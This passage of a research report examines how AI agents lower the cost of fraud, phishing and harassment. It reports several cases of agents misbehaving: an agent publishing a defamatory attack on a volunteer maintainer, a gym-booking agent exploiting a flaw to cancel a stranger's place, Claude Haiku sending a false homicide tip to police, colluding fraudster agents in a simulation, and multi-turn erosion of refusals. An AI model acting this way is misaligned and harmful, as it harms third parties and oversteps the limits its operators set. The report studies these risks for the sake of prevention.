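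None of these tests lasted for weeks. The closest to a long run was Cassandra's fortnight with Hannah Fry, which had engineers on hand. Agents tend to go wrong over long tasks, and Ren and colleagues found that the fraud agents' most common faults were repeating steps, failing to notice when to stop and drifting off task. The first two would lose a fraudster money, but they would hardly bother an operator who wants to wear somebody down, because they may leave the target worse off than a competent agent would.

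### Posing as many people

Ren and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether agents do more harm as a group. They built a simulated social network with 100 ordinary users and 10 fraudsters, all played by language models. The fraudsters could post, comment and send private messages, and they began with posts based on 28 kinds of fraud, from fake investments to fake romances. They were told to get as many people as possible to transfer money, but could decide how to do it and whether to cooperate.

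When the fraudsters ran on DeepSeek-R1, 41% of the ordinary users lost money if the fraudsters could confer in private, compared with 17% if they could not. The cooperating agents kept one another's posts visible by commenting on them, and often approached the same victim from several accounts. To do the same, a human operator would have to write as ten different people and keep track of what each had said.

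The 41% is the highest result among more than a dozen models. Most of the others defrauded 6% of users or fewer, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet defrauded 17%. Activity alone didn't explain the differences, since Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B posted more often than DeepSeek-R1 but defrauded only 2%. The results also depend heavily on which model plays the victims. When the weaker DeepSeek-V3 played the fraudster, replacing the ordinary users' model with a stronger one cut their losses from 11% to 1%. Real people may be warier than the weaker model or more gullible than the stronger one, so the simulation is better evidence that cooperation between accounts helps fraudsters than of how many people they would defraud.

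The share of users who lost money also fell as the network grew. The same ten fraudsters took money from 12 users in a network of 100, 15 in a network of 200 and 7 in a network of 500. The simulation allowed them to be only about as active as ordinary users, so an operator who wanted more victims would have needed more accounts. A monitoring model that banned suspicious users caught about three-quarters of the fraudsters without banning anybody innocent, and reduced the share of users who lost money from 15% to 3%.

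In 2026, the journal *Science* published a forecast of a much larger version of this. In the 2025 preprint, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues define a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, coordinate while varying what they write, adapt to responses, need little supervision and can work across several platforms. They expect that one person could run thousands of such personas. Among other uses, a swarm could direct tailored abuse at a politician, journalist or academic and make it look spontaneous. The target might leave public life before anyone had told the abuse apart from real criticism.

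Schroeder and colleagues call these paths to harm "conditional claims", and they have not measured a swarm doing this. Their main measurement is of a campaign that people ran by hand. When Russia's Internet Research Agency tried to influence Americans on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of its material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues take this as an example of the limits of human labour, which AI could lift. But if the posts failed because they reached few people who were open to persuasion, posting more might fail too. The forecast is more convincing for harassment, because 1,000 abusive messages can drive someone offline without persuading anyone.

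### Bearing unpleasant exchanges

Harassing or defrauding people by hand means reading their anger and distress, and sometimes getting abuse in return. None of the tests measured how many people this puts off, but organised fraud offers a hint. Heiding and Lermen worked with Reuters journalists who documented criminal groups in Southeast Asia that abduct people and force them to run scams, now with the help of language models. The groups use captives partly because their labour is cheap, and perhaps also because few people would willingly lie to frightened strangers all day.

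An agent can send hostile messages without its operator having to see the replies. This removes a deterrent for people who find confrontation unpleasant, such as someone with a grievance who would never shout at a neighbour in person. Committed trolls enjoy the argument, so for them it removes no deterrent.

### What the operator still has to supply

In the simulation, every fraudster had an account from the start. On a real platform, somebody has to open the account, often with a phone number, and replace it after a ban. Email requires an address that people will trust. Heiding and colleagues had to send from their own domain, and participants most often gave the sender as their reason for being suspicious. They estimated that replacing domains that spam filters had started blocking would cost about a cent per email. An operator who lets Muse or a Dot write from a normal personal account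 avoids this expense, but every message then carries the operator's name.

Delivery is harder to assess from the Braunschweig trial because the university put the researchers' server on its spam filter's list of approved senders. When Czybik and colleagues exposed 3,949 emails to the university's commercial security systems, the systems flagged one. The text evidently contained little that filters could detect, though the researchers say a filter could have learned to recognise the sender names they reused.

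Another language model may detect more. Heiding and colleagues had two models rate the 51 AI-written emails from their trial. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged all of them and GPT-4o flagged 15%. Claude flagged none of 18 legitimate emails, but that sample is too small to show its false-alarm rate in a busy inbox. Screening cost between a third of a cent and a cent per email, so a recipient could check a message for less than it cost to write one.

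Getting money takes further steps. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a click often isn't enough to compromise a computer, because security software checks links and blocks automatic downloads. A thief who does compromise one still needs money mules, whose scarcity limited fraud in Herley's account.

Someone also has to build the system. Heiding and colleagues estimate that theirs took 260 hours, or about $16,000 of an engineer's time. Few people would spend that on a grudge against a neighbour. General-purpose agents reduce this work more than anything in the phishing trials, because they already come with a browser, a memory and access to email.

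### The price of an act

Both phishing trials recorded what a personalised email cost to research and write. Heiding and colleagues also give the average hourly wage in the United States ($34.55) and worldwide ($2.25), which can be used to price the time a person would have spent.

| Cost of one personalised email | Czybik and colleagues | Heiding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Time by hand | 7 minutes | 34 minutes |
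| That time at the American wage | $4.03 | $19.58 |
| That time at the world average wage | $0.26 | $1.28 |
| Cost by machine | $0.03 | $0.04 |

The machine is 130 to 490 times cheaper for an average American and 9 to 32 times cheaper for someone on the world average wage, so people whose time is worth most save the most. At three cents, a targeted message still costs nearly 400 times what commercial spammers charged to send a message in 2008.

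Heiding and colleagues used a version of Becker's model to work out whether automated phishing pays. They assumed that a successful fraud brings in $136, that 2.35% of clicks lead to one, and that each automated email takes a minute of the operator's time. On these assumptions, an American would make $66 an hour more than in an average job, but $31 an hour less if they wrote the emails by hand. The result depends heavily on the 54% click rate. With the 10% rate from Braunschweig, by the same formula, the American would lose about $18 an hour compared with an average job, and someone on the world average wage would gain about $14. The model also leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money, so all these figures overstate what the fraudster would make.

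An agent that chooses its own steps can cost far more than a fixed sequence of steps. Cassandra ran up about $100 while failing to buy paperclips, which would have paid for more than 3,000 of the automatically personalised emails in Braunschweig. Those emails were produced by the same steps for every recipient, whereas Cassandra chose each step itself, kept running into obstacles and re-sent its whole history every time. A harassment campaign in which an agent reads replies and looks for new ways to reach its target would probably cost an amount somewhere between the two. Prices have also fallen. With OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, at a seventh of the price, the failed errand would cost about $14.

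Many operators won't pay for each act. A $20 monthly subscription to Dots costs an average American about 35 minutes' wages, and messages within its usage limits cost nothing extra.

### Refusals as a cost that developers add

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. A refusal slows down an ill-disposed operator, who then has to spend time finding another model or doing the job themselves. How much it slows them down depends on how often models refuse and how easily the operator can find an alternative.

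*AgentHarm* (2024), an early test by Xander Davies and co-authors, gave agents 110 openly malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud and harassment. It used simulated tools and mostly a single request per task. Later tests more closely imitate a determined person. *ANCHOR*, for example, takes illegal tasks from American court cases and simulates a user who keeps trying after a refusal. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) reused the AgentHarm scenarios and found that agents completed substantially more of the illicit tasks over a conversation than in response to one prompt, so an initial refusal is a poor guide to what an agent will eventually do.

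Refusal rates in the other tests were mostly low. In the harassment simulation, Gemini 2.0 Flash refused 25% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B refused 11% of the time. In the fraud simulation, Llama 3.1 405B often chose to do nothing, but hardly any other model declined to take part. Even the cautious Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused only 0.3% of the time. The models may have complied more readily because no real person stood to lose money. Heiding and colleagues saw no refusals when they asked models to research real people, perhaps because looking somebody up is an ordinary request.

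Some developers' models comply with harmful requests much less often than others. Heiding and Lermen sent each of six models 40 requests for scam messages aimed at older people. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 helped least. Each of the other four, from Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta, complied with at least 70% of the requests in one or more of the test's four categories. An operator refused by one company's model can therefore try another's within minutes.

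All these rates come from models released in 2024 or 2025, so they don't measure how often the models behind Muse or Dots refuse. Improvements in new models don't change the old ones that people have already downloaded. A model that runs on the operator's own computer may have weaker limits or none, and no company can see what it is doing or cut off the operator's access. Padhi and colleagues altered a copy of Llama to make it more abusive, and its refusal rate fell to about 1%. The automatically personalised emails in Braunschweig also came from local models. Running a local model takes more skill than subscribing to a service, and lacking that skill is now a larger part of what stops a spiteful person from running a working campaign.

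Refusals are least useful against nuisances. As Heiding and colleagues point out, a good phishing email may differ from a legitimate one only in the sender's intent. A model asked to write an objection to a planning application cannot distinguish an operator's first objection from their two-hundredth under different names unless it has a record of the others. Refusing all such requests would also deny help to residents with genuine objections.

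## Reported incidents of harassment and unwanted contact by agents

In February 2026 an AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. The attack, the agent's activity log and its configuration file are all public, so this case comes closer than any laboratory test to showing an agent harassing a real person. But only the operator knows whether a human asked for the attack.

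### A rejected contribution

The programmer was Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who helps maintain matplotlib in his spare time. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he writes that people download the library about 130 million times a month, and that its volunteers were struggling with a surge of poor contributions produced with AI. They had required a human who understood the code to vouch for every change.

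An agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement on GitHub, where the volunteers review changes. The agent's website said it was an AI agent, so Shambaugh closed the request. He explained in a follow-up post that he had reserved the task for beginners and had spent longer describing it than it would have taken him to make the change himself. The maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile to be worth having, so they would have rejected it whoever had proposed it.

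On 11 February the agent replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words with Shambaugh's name in the title. The agent had searched his past contributions and accused him of hypocrisy because he had submitted speed improvements of his own. The post called him prejudiced and blamed the rejection on insecurity and fear of competition. It also used personal information from elsewhere on the internet and presented invented details as fact. A second post listed lessons from the dispute, including "Research is weaponizable". According to *WTF*, a report on the German technology site heise, the agent apologised a day later and wrote that it had "crossed a line", but the attack stayed online.

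About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link to its blog without reading his account. These were only the comments he happened to come across, but the post seems to have persuaded some people. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations that an AI had made up and attributed to him. It withdrew the article and apologised.

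In an interview with Weiss in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh said he didn't consider the post libellous, because the untrue parts did him no material harm. It didn't frighten him either, because he knew an agent had written it and didn't picture an unhinged person behind it. Someone without his technical background might well have pictured one. A long, well-researched attack used to be a sign that someone was angry enough to spend an evening or more on it, which gave the target a reason to worry about what that person might do next. Agents make that sign much less reliable, but a target who can't tell whether a person is behind an attack still has to take the possibility seriously.

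### The person behind MJ Rathbun

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack, and Shambaugh reproduced their statement and the agent's configuration file. The operator said they had set up the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could find and fix bugs in scientific software. It ran on OpenClaw in a virtual machine, with its own accounts, and switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it was doing.

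The operator had told the agent to schedule its own reminders to look for projects, submit changes and answer anyone who mentioned it. They had also asked it to keep a blog so that they could read about its work instead of getting messages. The operator's replies were usually five to ten words long, and many were questions such as "any blog updates?" When the agent reported other people's comments, the operator usually told it to respond by itself. They said they had not ordered the attack or read it beforehand. When the agent told them about the hostile reaction, they replied that it should act more professionally.

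OpenClaw agents take their personality from a file called SOUL.md, written in ordinary English. This agent's file described it as a "scientific programming God". Its instructions were to have strong opinions, work things out before asking for help, support free speech and not back down when it was right. The only firm rule was not to be an "asshole" or leak private information, and everything else was "fair game". The file contained no instruction to attack people and none of the elaborate tricks that people use to get around a model's safety training.

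An OpenClaw agent can edit this file, and the default version includes an invitation to do so. The operator didn't know when the lines about free speech and standing firm had appeared, so the agent may have added them.

Shambaugh considered three explanations and put odds on each.

| Explanation | Odds | Main evidence he gives |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval | 75% | Activity day and night, research too fast for a person, an apology and no further attacks |
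| The operator ordered or approved it | 20% | An anonymous statement that nobody can verify, a half-hearted apology, six days of silence |
| A person wrote it and posed as an agent | 5% | No earlier attack of this type, and many humans posing as agents on Moltbook |

The activity log is good evidence against the last explanation. Shambaugh found that the account had worked at regular intervals for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, which a person could hardly have kept up, and that it had published the attack eight hours in. The log doesn't help much in choosing between the first two explanations, because it records only what the agent did on GitHub and would not show a one-line order from the operator. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, thought an OpenClaw agent might well publish such an attack by itself, but noted that it would also be trivial to prompt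 one to do it.

The configuration file is weaker evidence than it looks. The version the agent had published matched the operator's, apart from some missing lines at the end, but the operator controlled the agent and could have written both. The odds are also the victim's judgement, although he had studied the case more closely than anyone else and had no obvious reason to favour the explanation that blames the operator least.

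If the first explanation is right, the decision model from the invented city doesn't describe what happened. The operator had nothing to gain from attacking a stranger and never considered doing it. They decided only to run an agent with a public blog and no supervision, though reading the post before it went online would have taken a few minutes. Running the agent this way carried little risk for them because any mistakes would harm other people.

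The six days are harder to excuse as carelessness, because by then the operator knew about the attack and could have switched the agent off in seconds. The agent went on submitting code to other projects and writing about its experiences. Shambaugh suspects the operator was too interested in the experiment to stop it. The operator eventually deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026).

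The second explanation would fit the argument from scarce agency much better. An operator annoyed by a rejection could have sent a short message telling the agent to research the victim's history and publish an attack, and the agent could have done both within an hour or two. The operator could then have blamed the agent if anyone identified them.

If a person wrote the attack and only pretended to be an agent, the case provides almost no evidence about what agents do, though it would show that people already find it useful to blame an AI for their own actions.

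Shambaugh argues that the choice between these explanations matters less than people think, since anybody could now produce such an attack on purpose. That is a fair point about what is possible, but the choice still matters a good deal for prevention. The threat of punishment might deter an operator who wants to hurt somebody, but it does little about one who never reads what the agent publishes. Software that holds back a post about a named person until somebody approves it would probably do more in that case.

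### Agents looking for work

Most unwanted contact from agents has been much milder than this. Willison recalls that in December 2025 agents from a project called AI Village pestered well-known open-source programmers with "acts of kindness" that wasted their time. By September 2026, agents run by strangers were doing something similar to earn money.

*AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) describes iLands, a service on which people can set up agents that look for paid work online. An agent's earnings can pay for the computing it needs to keep running, and in theory its operator can make a profit. The agents emailed journalists, lawyers and academics to offer services that few people would want. One offered to check an article's facts for $20, another had found small mistakes in out-of-print maps, and a third offered to describe what it saw on surveillance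 cameras exposed on the internet. The news site 404 Media received three more emails during the few hours its reporters spent writing the article. Some agents had begun to pitch journalists a story about how few people were buying what agents offered.

Jeff Sebo, a New York University academic who studies AI consciousness and welfare, estimated he had received about 40 such emails in a week. Almost all began by mentioning his research. A few contained only questions, but most were requests for money, as a donation or as payment for work.

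The founder of iLands, Kaixin Tang, apologised to him publicly. Tang said that a review had found no instruction from the platform and no human coordination behind the emails, but accepted that they were still a burden. The company added an unsubscribe link, which 404 Media confirmed was working, and said it was considering limits on how many emails agents could send and ways to stop several agents from contacting the same person.

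Nobody outside the company has checked that review. Its finding is plausible but less reassuring than it sounds. If each agent independently looks for somebody who might care about an AI agent's thoughts, many of them will find the same few names. If 10,000 operators each run one agent, and every agent sends one polite email to each of the same ten experts, no operator has sent more than ten emails but each expert has received 10,000. Few people with the same idea would have bothered to find Sebo's work, read enough to mention it and write to him. The platform had given the agents an email account and a need for money, so it did not have to tell them to write to anyone in particular.

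These are nuisances in the strict sense. The operators apparently wanted income, and none of them had anything against Sebo. They didn't know the emails existed, so conscience could hardly have restrained them.

In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, Schneier (2026) published two messages that agents had sent him. The first agent, Tenner, described itself as an autonomous copy of Claude. Its operator had given it a server, $4.75 in cryptocurrency and 24 hours to turn that into $10. Its rules barred it from using the operator's identity, from forging documents or bypassing identity checks, and from claiming to be human if somebody sincerely asked. After about 20 hours it wrote to Schneier about the obstacles it had met on websites. It had sent seven emails in all, and six mail servers had accepted them. The second agent had surveyed the sign-up forms of several hundred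 online communities and suggested that he might like to link to the results.

Schneier found the messages "vaguely coherent" and observed that plenty of humans also write to him with random security problems. He could not check who had written them, and much of what the senders said about themselves is unconfirmed. But both senders were polite and identified themselves as AIs. Two such emails do no harm. Tenner's is interesting mainly because it had so little to do with the agent's task. The agent had a deadline and a metered budget, and it used some of both to write an email that made no request. Its operator may not have known about the email until Schneier published it.

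Volume can be a problem even when the messages aren't addressed to anyone. Willison describes agents, apparently belonging to OpenAI, that made about 13,000 edits in a week to a dormant wiki for German software developers. A human moderator had been cleaning up after them. At ten seconds per edit, checking them all would have taken the moderator 36 hours.

### A waiting list at a gym

The agents on iLands took up some of strangers' attention, but a gym member in Australia apparently suffered a more definite loss. On 10 August 2026, Australia's ABC News reported that a man's AI assistant had broken into a gym's booking system. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* dates the event to 30 April and identifies the man as Andrew Bird. He had grown tired of competing for popular classes and set up an OpenClaw agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to book them for him.

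According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the agent found a security flaw and used it to book classes months beyond the normal limit. Later, when Bird was fourth on a waiting list, he asked about moving up, and the agent discovered that the system let any user cancel anyone else's reservation. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* quotes the agent's message to Bird, which said it had tested this on the person in first place and that Bird had "moved from #4 to #3 already". When he asked the agent to undo the change, it told him it couldn't.

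Reports differ on whether Bird asked the agent to move him up or only asked whether it was possible. Either way, he wanted to move up, as nearly everybody on a waiting list does. Few people would examine the software behind a booking page to do so, and most of those who could would hesitate to cancel a stranger's place. The agent supplied the skill, and because it acted before telling him, Bird never had to decide whether to cancel someone's place, which might have troubled his conscience. OODA Loop's *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot* quotes Bird as writing on his blog that the agent "was not malicious. It was helpful."

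Anybody could have cancelled other people's bookings all along, but the missing check did no harm while nobody looked for it. The gym had been relying, presumably without knowing it, on its members' lack of skill or interest. Surden described this sort of accidental protection in the case of court records.

The evidence for this widely reported story is thin. The AI Incident Database lists only two reports, ABC's and Bird's own blog post, which he has since deleted. The Australian government's cyber security agency issued a warning about the case the day after ABC's report, but based it on that report (ASD, 2026). Neither Anthropic nor the company behind the booking software answered Engadget's questions. The only evidence is therefore the account of Bird, who works in the AI industry, and the messages he says his agent sent. Nothing in the account is technically far-fetched, but the number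 of outlets that repeated it doesn't make it more certain.

In both this case and Shambaugh's, a person stood between the agent and its goal. Neither operator is known to have told the agent to do anything to that person. An operator who tells an agent to pursue a goal resourcefully may not think of other people as obstacles, but the agent can treat them as obstacles when it looks for ways to reach that goal.

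### A false tip to the police

The AI company Anthropic disclosed on 9 October 2026 that Claude Haiku 4.5, which it was operating, had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The police confirmed that they had received it.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's report. The model's job was to visit randomly selected web pages, think of example tasks and carry them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out filling in forms. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for witnesses. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of a suspect.

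According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Claude sent the police the false tip at about 11:30 p.m. on 18 July, and Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. The police had received it as spam and never passed it on to investigators. They still called the delay unacceptable, and Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes them as saying that such cases involve real victims and grieving families.

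Many people could invent a sighting and type it into that form within a minute, so effort can't be the main reason few do. Someone who lies to murder detectives risks prosecution, and would have to be callous towards the victim's family or very attention-seeking. The agent had none of these reasons to hold back, but it had no motive for lying either. It was carrying out a task, and its list of prohibitions didn't mention forms. Scarce agency had still protected the police indirectly, because until recently nobody had a reason to send something round the internet at random to find forms and fill them in.

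Anthropic took ten weeks to notice what had happened, even though it employs people to test AI models and keeps logs of what the models do. An ordinary operator who lets an agent work overnight is unlikely to read its logs at all. The company's report also describes Claude models exploiting software flaws on outside servers and getting around restrictions on paid data. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for its internal tests until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

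The spam filter kept the tip from doing much damage. But if a tip line made its filter much stricter, it would risk blocking real witnesses, who may also send vague, anonymous tips late at night.

### Operators who meant to do harm

The argument from scarce agency is mostly about people who want to hurt others. None of these cases is known to have involved an operator who did, although Shambaugh's may have.

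Break-ins are the easiest kind of deliberate misuse to document, because victims and security companies can compare traces. The attacker in Amazon's report broke into about 17 devices a day. iTnews' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) reported in October that a single hacker had used AI agents to help break into scores of websites, and had targeted online shops in Australia, Canada, the United States and Japan. If the hacker spent $3,000 and got into 60 sites, each site cost $50, which is less than a few hours of a competent human intruder's time would cost in any of those countries.

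Both cases support the premise that agents and similar AI tools let one operator reach far more victims. It is less clear how much of the work the AI did, because the attacker in the Amazon case was still directing it. Both attackers had broken into strangers' systems, which is closer to the scalable fraud Herley describes than to a personal grudge.

A stalker usually wants to reach one person, so the number of victims is a poor measure of what automation adds to stalking. An agent helps by supplying more accounts, messages and hours. A commenter on Shambaugh's blog described something similar. She wrote that she had deleted a social media page because a stalker had programmed 300 bots with her personal information and set them to insult her. She said that dealing with them was "an absurd amount of work" for an ordinary user, and that neither the police nor the websites were much help.

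Nobody has verified her story, and she didn't say whether the bots used language models. People could run hundreds of crude automated accounts long before AI agents existed. If her story is accurate, a count of victims would include her once, just as it would include someone who received a single nasty letter, even though blocking 300 accounts is far more work than throwing a letter away.

Shambaugh also argues that one person used to be able to ruin a few lives at a time, but somebody with a hundred agents could go after thousands. In the interview with Weiss, he adds that libel and extortion laws assume each offender has fewer than ten targets, and that a court case lasting years would be too slow to deal with more. His forecast goes beyond his own case, which involved one agent and one target. That agent apologised and moved on to other projects.

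An operator could carry out a hundred attacks like the one on Shambaugh with an agent no more capable than MJ Rathbun, given a list of names, enough accounts to publish from and models that didn't refuse. The accounts might be the hardest part to get, judging by the trouble Tenner had with sign-up pages.

### Why nobody can count the cases yet

One well-documented incident is enough to prove that something can happen. Since Anthropic's disclosure in July 2026, a police force can no longer dismiss the idea that an AI agent would invent a witness statement, as it might have done before. An incident can also show how something happens, if the logs and instructions survive. In the Philadelphia case, the list of prohibitions explains the false tip better than a general theory of AI misbehaviour would.

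Reported incidents of harassment by agents are almost useless for estimating how common it is. If one in 100,000 of Muse's 10 million account holders used an agent to harass somebody in a given month, there would be 100 victims, and if one in 1,000 did, there would be 10,000. Newspapers might report a handful of cases either way, because they look for stories that are new or strange.

The incidents that become public are also unrepresentative. MJ Rathbun, Tenner and the second agent that wrote to Schneier all said that they were AI agents, and so did at least some of those on iLands. Bird and Anthropic disclosed what their own agents had done. Shambaugh told Weiss that he had been lucky, because the agent identified itself, didn't write like a human and happened to pick a target who understood the technology. A stalker's agent would write from an ordinary account in a human name, and the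 victim would report harassment by a person, if they reported it at all. Malicious operators, as opposed to careless ones, therefore probably account for a larger share of incidents than the known cases suggest.

Other biases make the problem look larger than it is. Dozens of articles about a single gym booking can make it seem that there were many incidents. Some incidents may be hoaxes, since a rogue agent attracts more attention than a person who writes a rude blog post. Genuine harassment by an agent may also replace harassment that a person was already doing by hand. Someone who has tormented a former partner for years may start using an agent, which may make things worse for the victim without increasing the number of stalkers.

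Even a rough collection of cases would help with some of this, because researchers could compare how much each operator had automated and how long each incident lasted. On 14 November 2026, Matias (2026), who studies online harassment, asked on the social network Mastodon whether anyone was compiling one. He expected both directed and unintentional harassment by agents to become more common. He linked to only one example, the attack on Shambaugh nine months earlier.

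## Counts of spam, requests and complaints reaching people and institutions

Nobody counts harassment by agents, but email companies, courts and public offices do record how much they receive, and some of these records begin well before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They can show whether unwanted or burdensome messages have increased since AI made writing easier, but seldom whether a person or an agent decided to send a message.

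*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 surges in demand on public services that officials or reputable outlets attributed to AI. In 87% of them, language models had made it easy to write legally sophisticated text, and people usually handled the rest of the process themselves. The researchers saw no sign yet of more autonomous use, such as agents finding their own way through government websites. They use the term "agentic flooding" because they count ordinary chatbots as agents. By this report's narrower definition, few if any of the 84 cases are known to involve an agent.

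This may partly be because officials can often recognise AI writing in a long letter but not in a short online form. Agents could already be adding to demand for services that use such forms without anyone attributing the increase to AI.

### Email spam

Spam has become a slightly smaller share of email since AI began writing it. The security company Kaspersky put spam at 48.63% of the world's email in *Spam and phishing in 2022* and 45.60% in *Spam and phishing in 2023*. It reported 44.99% for 2025.

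Over roughly the same period, AI came to write much of the spam. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) describes the security company's study, with two American universities, of unwanted and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. The researchers assumed that people had written everything sent before ChatGPT's release, and used those emails to check how often their software mistook human writing for AI. Wang (2025), in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, reports that the study found AI had written just over 51% of spam and about 14% of emails that impersonate a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment.

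The two companies see different mail, so their figures can't easily be combined. According to Digitalisation World's *Barracuda Networks highlights rising email threats in 2026 report*, Barracuda classed only a third of the emails it examined in January 2026 as malicious or unwanted, well below Kaspersky's share for the year before. There is no sign in either company's figures that AI caused a surge. The decision model would predict this, because sending a million spam messages cost less than $80 in 2008, so there was hardly any effort left for AI to save. The spammers in Barracuda's study used AI mainly to polish their wording and to produce several versions of the same message.

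Phishing has not grown much either. APWG, an industry group that collects reports of phishing, counted 3.76 million attacks in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025, according to its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2025*. Its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* recorded 425,808 attacks in June 2026, the most in any month since April 2023, when there were 597,789. The group also counts email campaigns, which fell from 81,710 in the third quarter of 2025 to 35,583 in the first quarter of 2026, then rose to 83,951 in the second. Some of that swing may come from reporting, because mail systems sometimes stop people from forwarding phishing emails to the group.

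Harm could grow even if these counts stay steady, because they measure the number of attacks rather than how many succeed. Personalised emails got more clicks than generic ones in the Braunschweig trial, so the same number of attacks could now fool more people.

### Bug reports, code and manuscripts

Reporting a security flaw used to require finding one, or at least writing a plausible description. The curl project, whose free data-transfer program runs on billions of devices, began paying for such reports in 2019. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the payments in January 2026 after a flood of poor reports, many of them written with AI. By his count, more than 15% of reports had once described a real flaw, but fewer than 5% did in 2025, so volunteers were reading more than 20 reports for each real flaw.

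Other projects had similar trouble. *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article mainly about public services, mentions that poor AI-written reports had flooded many bug-reporting services over the past year. In January 2026, the drawing program tldraw began automatically closing all code contributions from outsiders, a stricter policy than matplotlib's rule that a human must vouch for each change. Such decisions are good evidence that volunteers were overwhelmed, but they don't show how many contributions were bad. Models have also become much better at finding real flaws since 2025, so curl's 5% is probably a poor guide to the reports that projects receive now. Valid reports usually take more of a volunteer's time than invalid ones, because somebody has to fix the flaw.

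Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, recall that *Clarkesworld*, a leading science fiction magazine, temporarily stopped taking submissions in February 2023 after receiving five times the usual number. ChatGPT had come out three months earlier, and ordinary people did not yet have agents that could find magazines and submit stories for them. Would-be authors were apparently willing to do that part themselves once the writing took no effort.

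Scientific papers are harder to produce from nothing, because most of them require data or a proof. Review articles and opinion papers need no new research, so more of the work was in the writing. In October 2025 the computer science section of arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, stopped accepting both kinds unless a journal or conference had already reviewed and accepted them. It was getting hundreds of review articles a month and blamed AI for making them quick to write. The number of research papers may be rising too, but it had been growing for decades before ChatGPT, so it is harder to tell how much AI has added.

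### Objections and complaints to public bodies

Lundblad wrote his essay after English councils turned to AI for planning applications, partly because of AI-written objections. In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that the councils were trialling an AI tool. A month later the government unveiled two more to speed up planning, according to Eichler (2026), *AI tools aimed at modernising planning unveiled*.

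No official statistics appear to separate AI-written objections from the rest. Even a reliable total would be hard to interpret, because one unpopular housing estate can attract more objections than a hundred loft conversions. A council would have to compare similar planning applications over several years. Schmitz and colleagues include British consultations on local plans, which set out where building may happen, among their cases. They class these consultations as having received both more responses and longer or more complex ones.

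English councils are supposed to decide planning applications on planning grounds, however many people object. The two-hundredth letter making the same point should therefore have little influence, although an officer still has to read it to find that out. An AI-written objection that cites a relevant policy the officer had missed is useful, and may change the decision on its own.

*AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload* (Thomas, 2026) describes a "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints to Newport City Council in Wales that is "only growing". BriefTea's *AI Emails Are Clogging UK Councils And MP Inboxes* summarises a Guardian report of November 2026 in which an MP's caseworker estimated that AI had written about half of the emails her office received. Local government lawyers said that complaints that used to fill two pages were often ten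 times longer, and that some reached 200 pages. At two minutes a page, a 200-page complaint takes nearly seven hours to read, compared with four minutes for a two-page one.

凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, adds that caseloads had at least doubled in some MPs' offices, according to their staff's union. Britain's information regulator said AI-generated requests for information are typically long and repetitive, with irrelevant remarks and sometimes invented facts, so officials struggle to work out what the person wants to know.

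One organisation in these reports, Transport for London, gave an actual count. It received a record 4,769 information requests in 2025–26, but this was only 5% above the previous peak, or about 230 more requests, which is fewer than one extra per working day. The caseworker's estimate and this count are compatible if most AI-written messages come from people who would have written anyway. Staff could still have far more to read if the messages are longer. In Schmitz and colleagues' data, 90% of the surges involved longer or more complex submissions, while 60% involved more submissions.

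Some complaint totals have risen much faster. Сизов reports that complaints to England's Housing Ombudsman, which handles disputes between tenants and social landlords, rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025. Complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau increased fivefold over the same period. But other things besides AI also changed. From October 2022, English tenants no longer had to go through an MP or councillor, or else wait eight weeks, before approaching the ombudsman. The following month, an inquest found that mould in a rented flat had killed two-year-old Awaab Ishak, which drew national attention to bad housing. In both countries, firms that submit claims for other people may also have added to the total. Schmitz and colleagues note that such firms have long sent template complaints in bulk, and AI makes this cheaper too.

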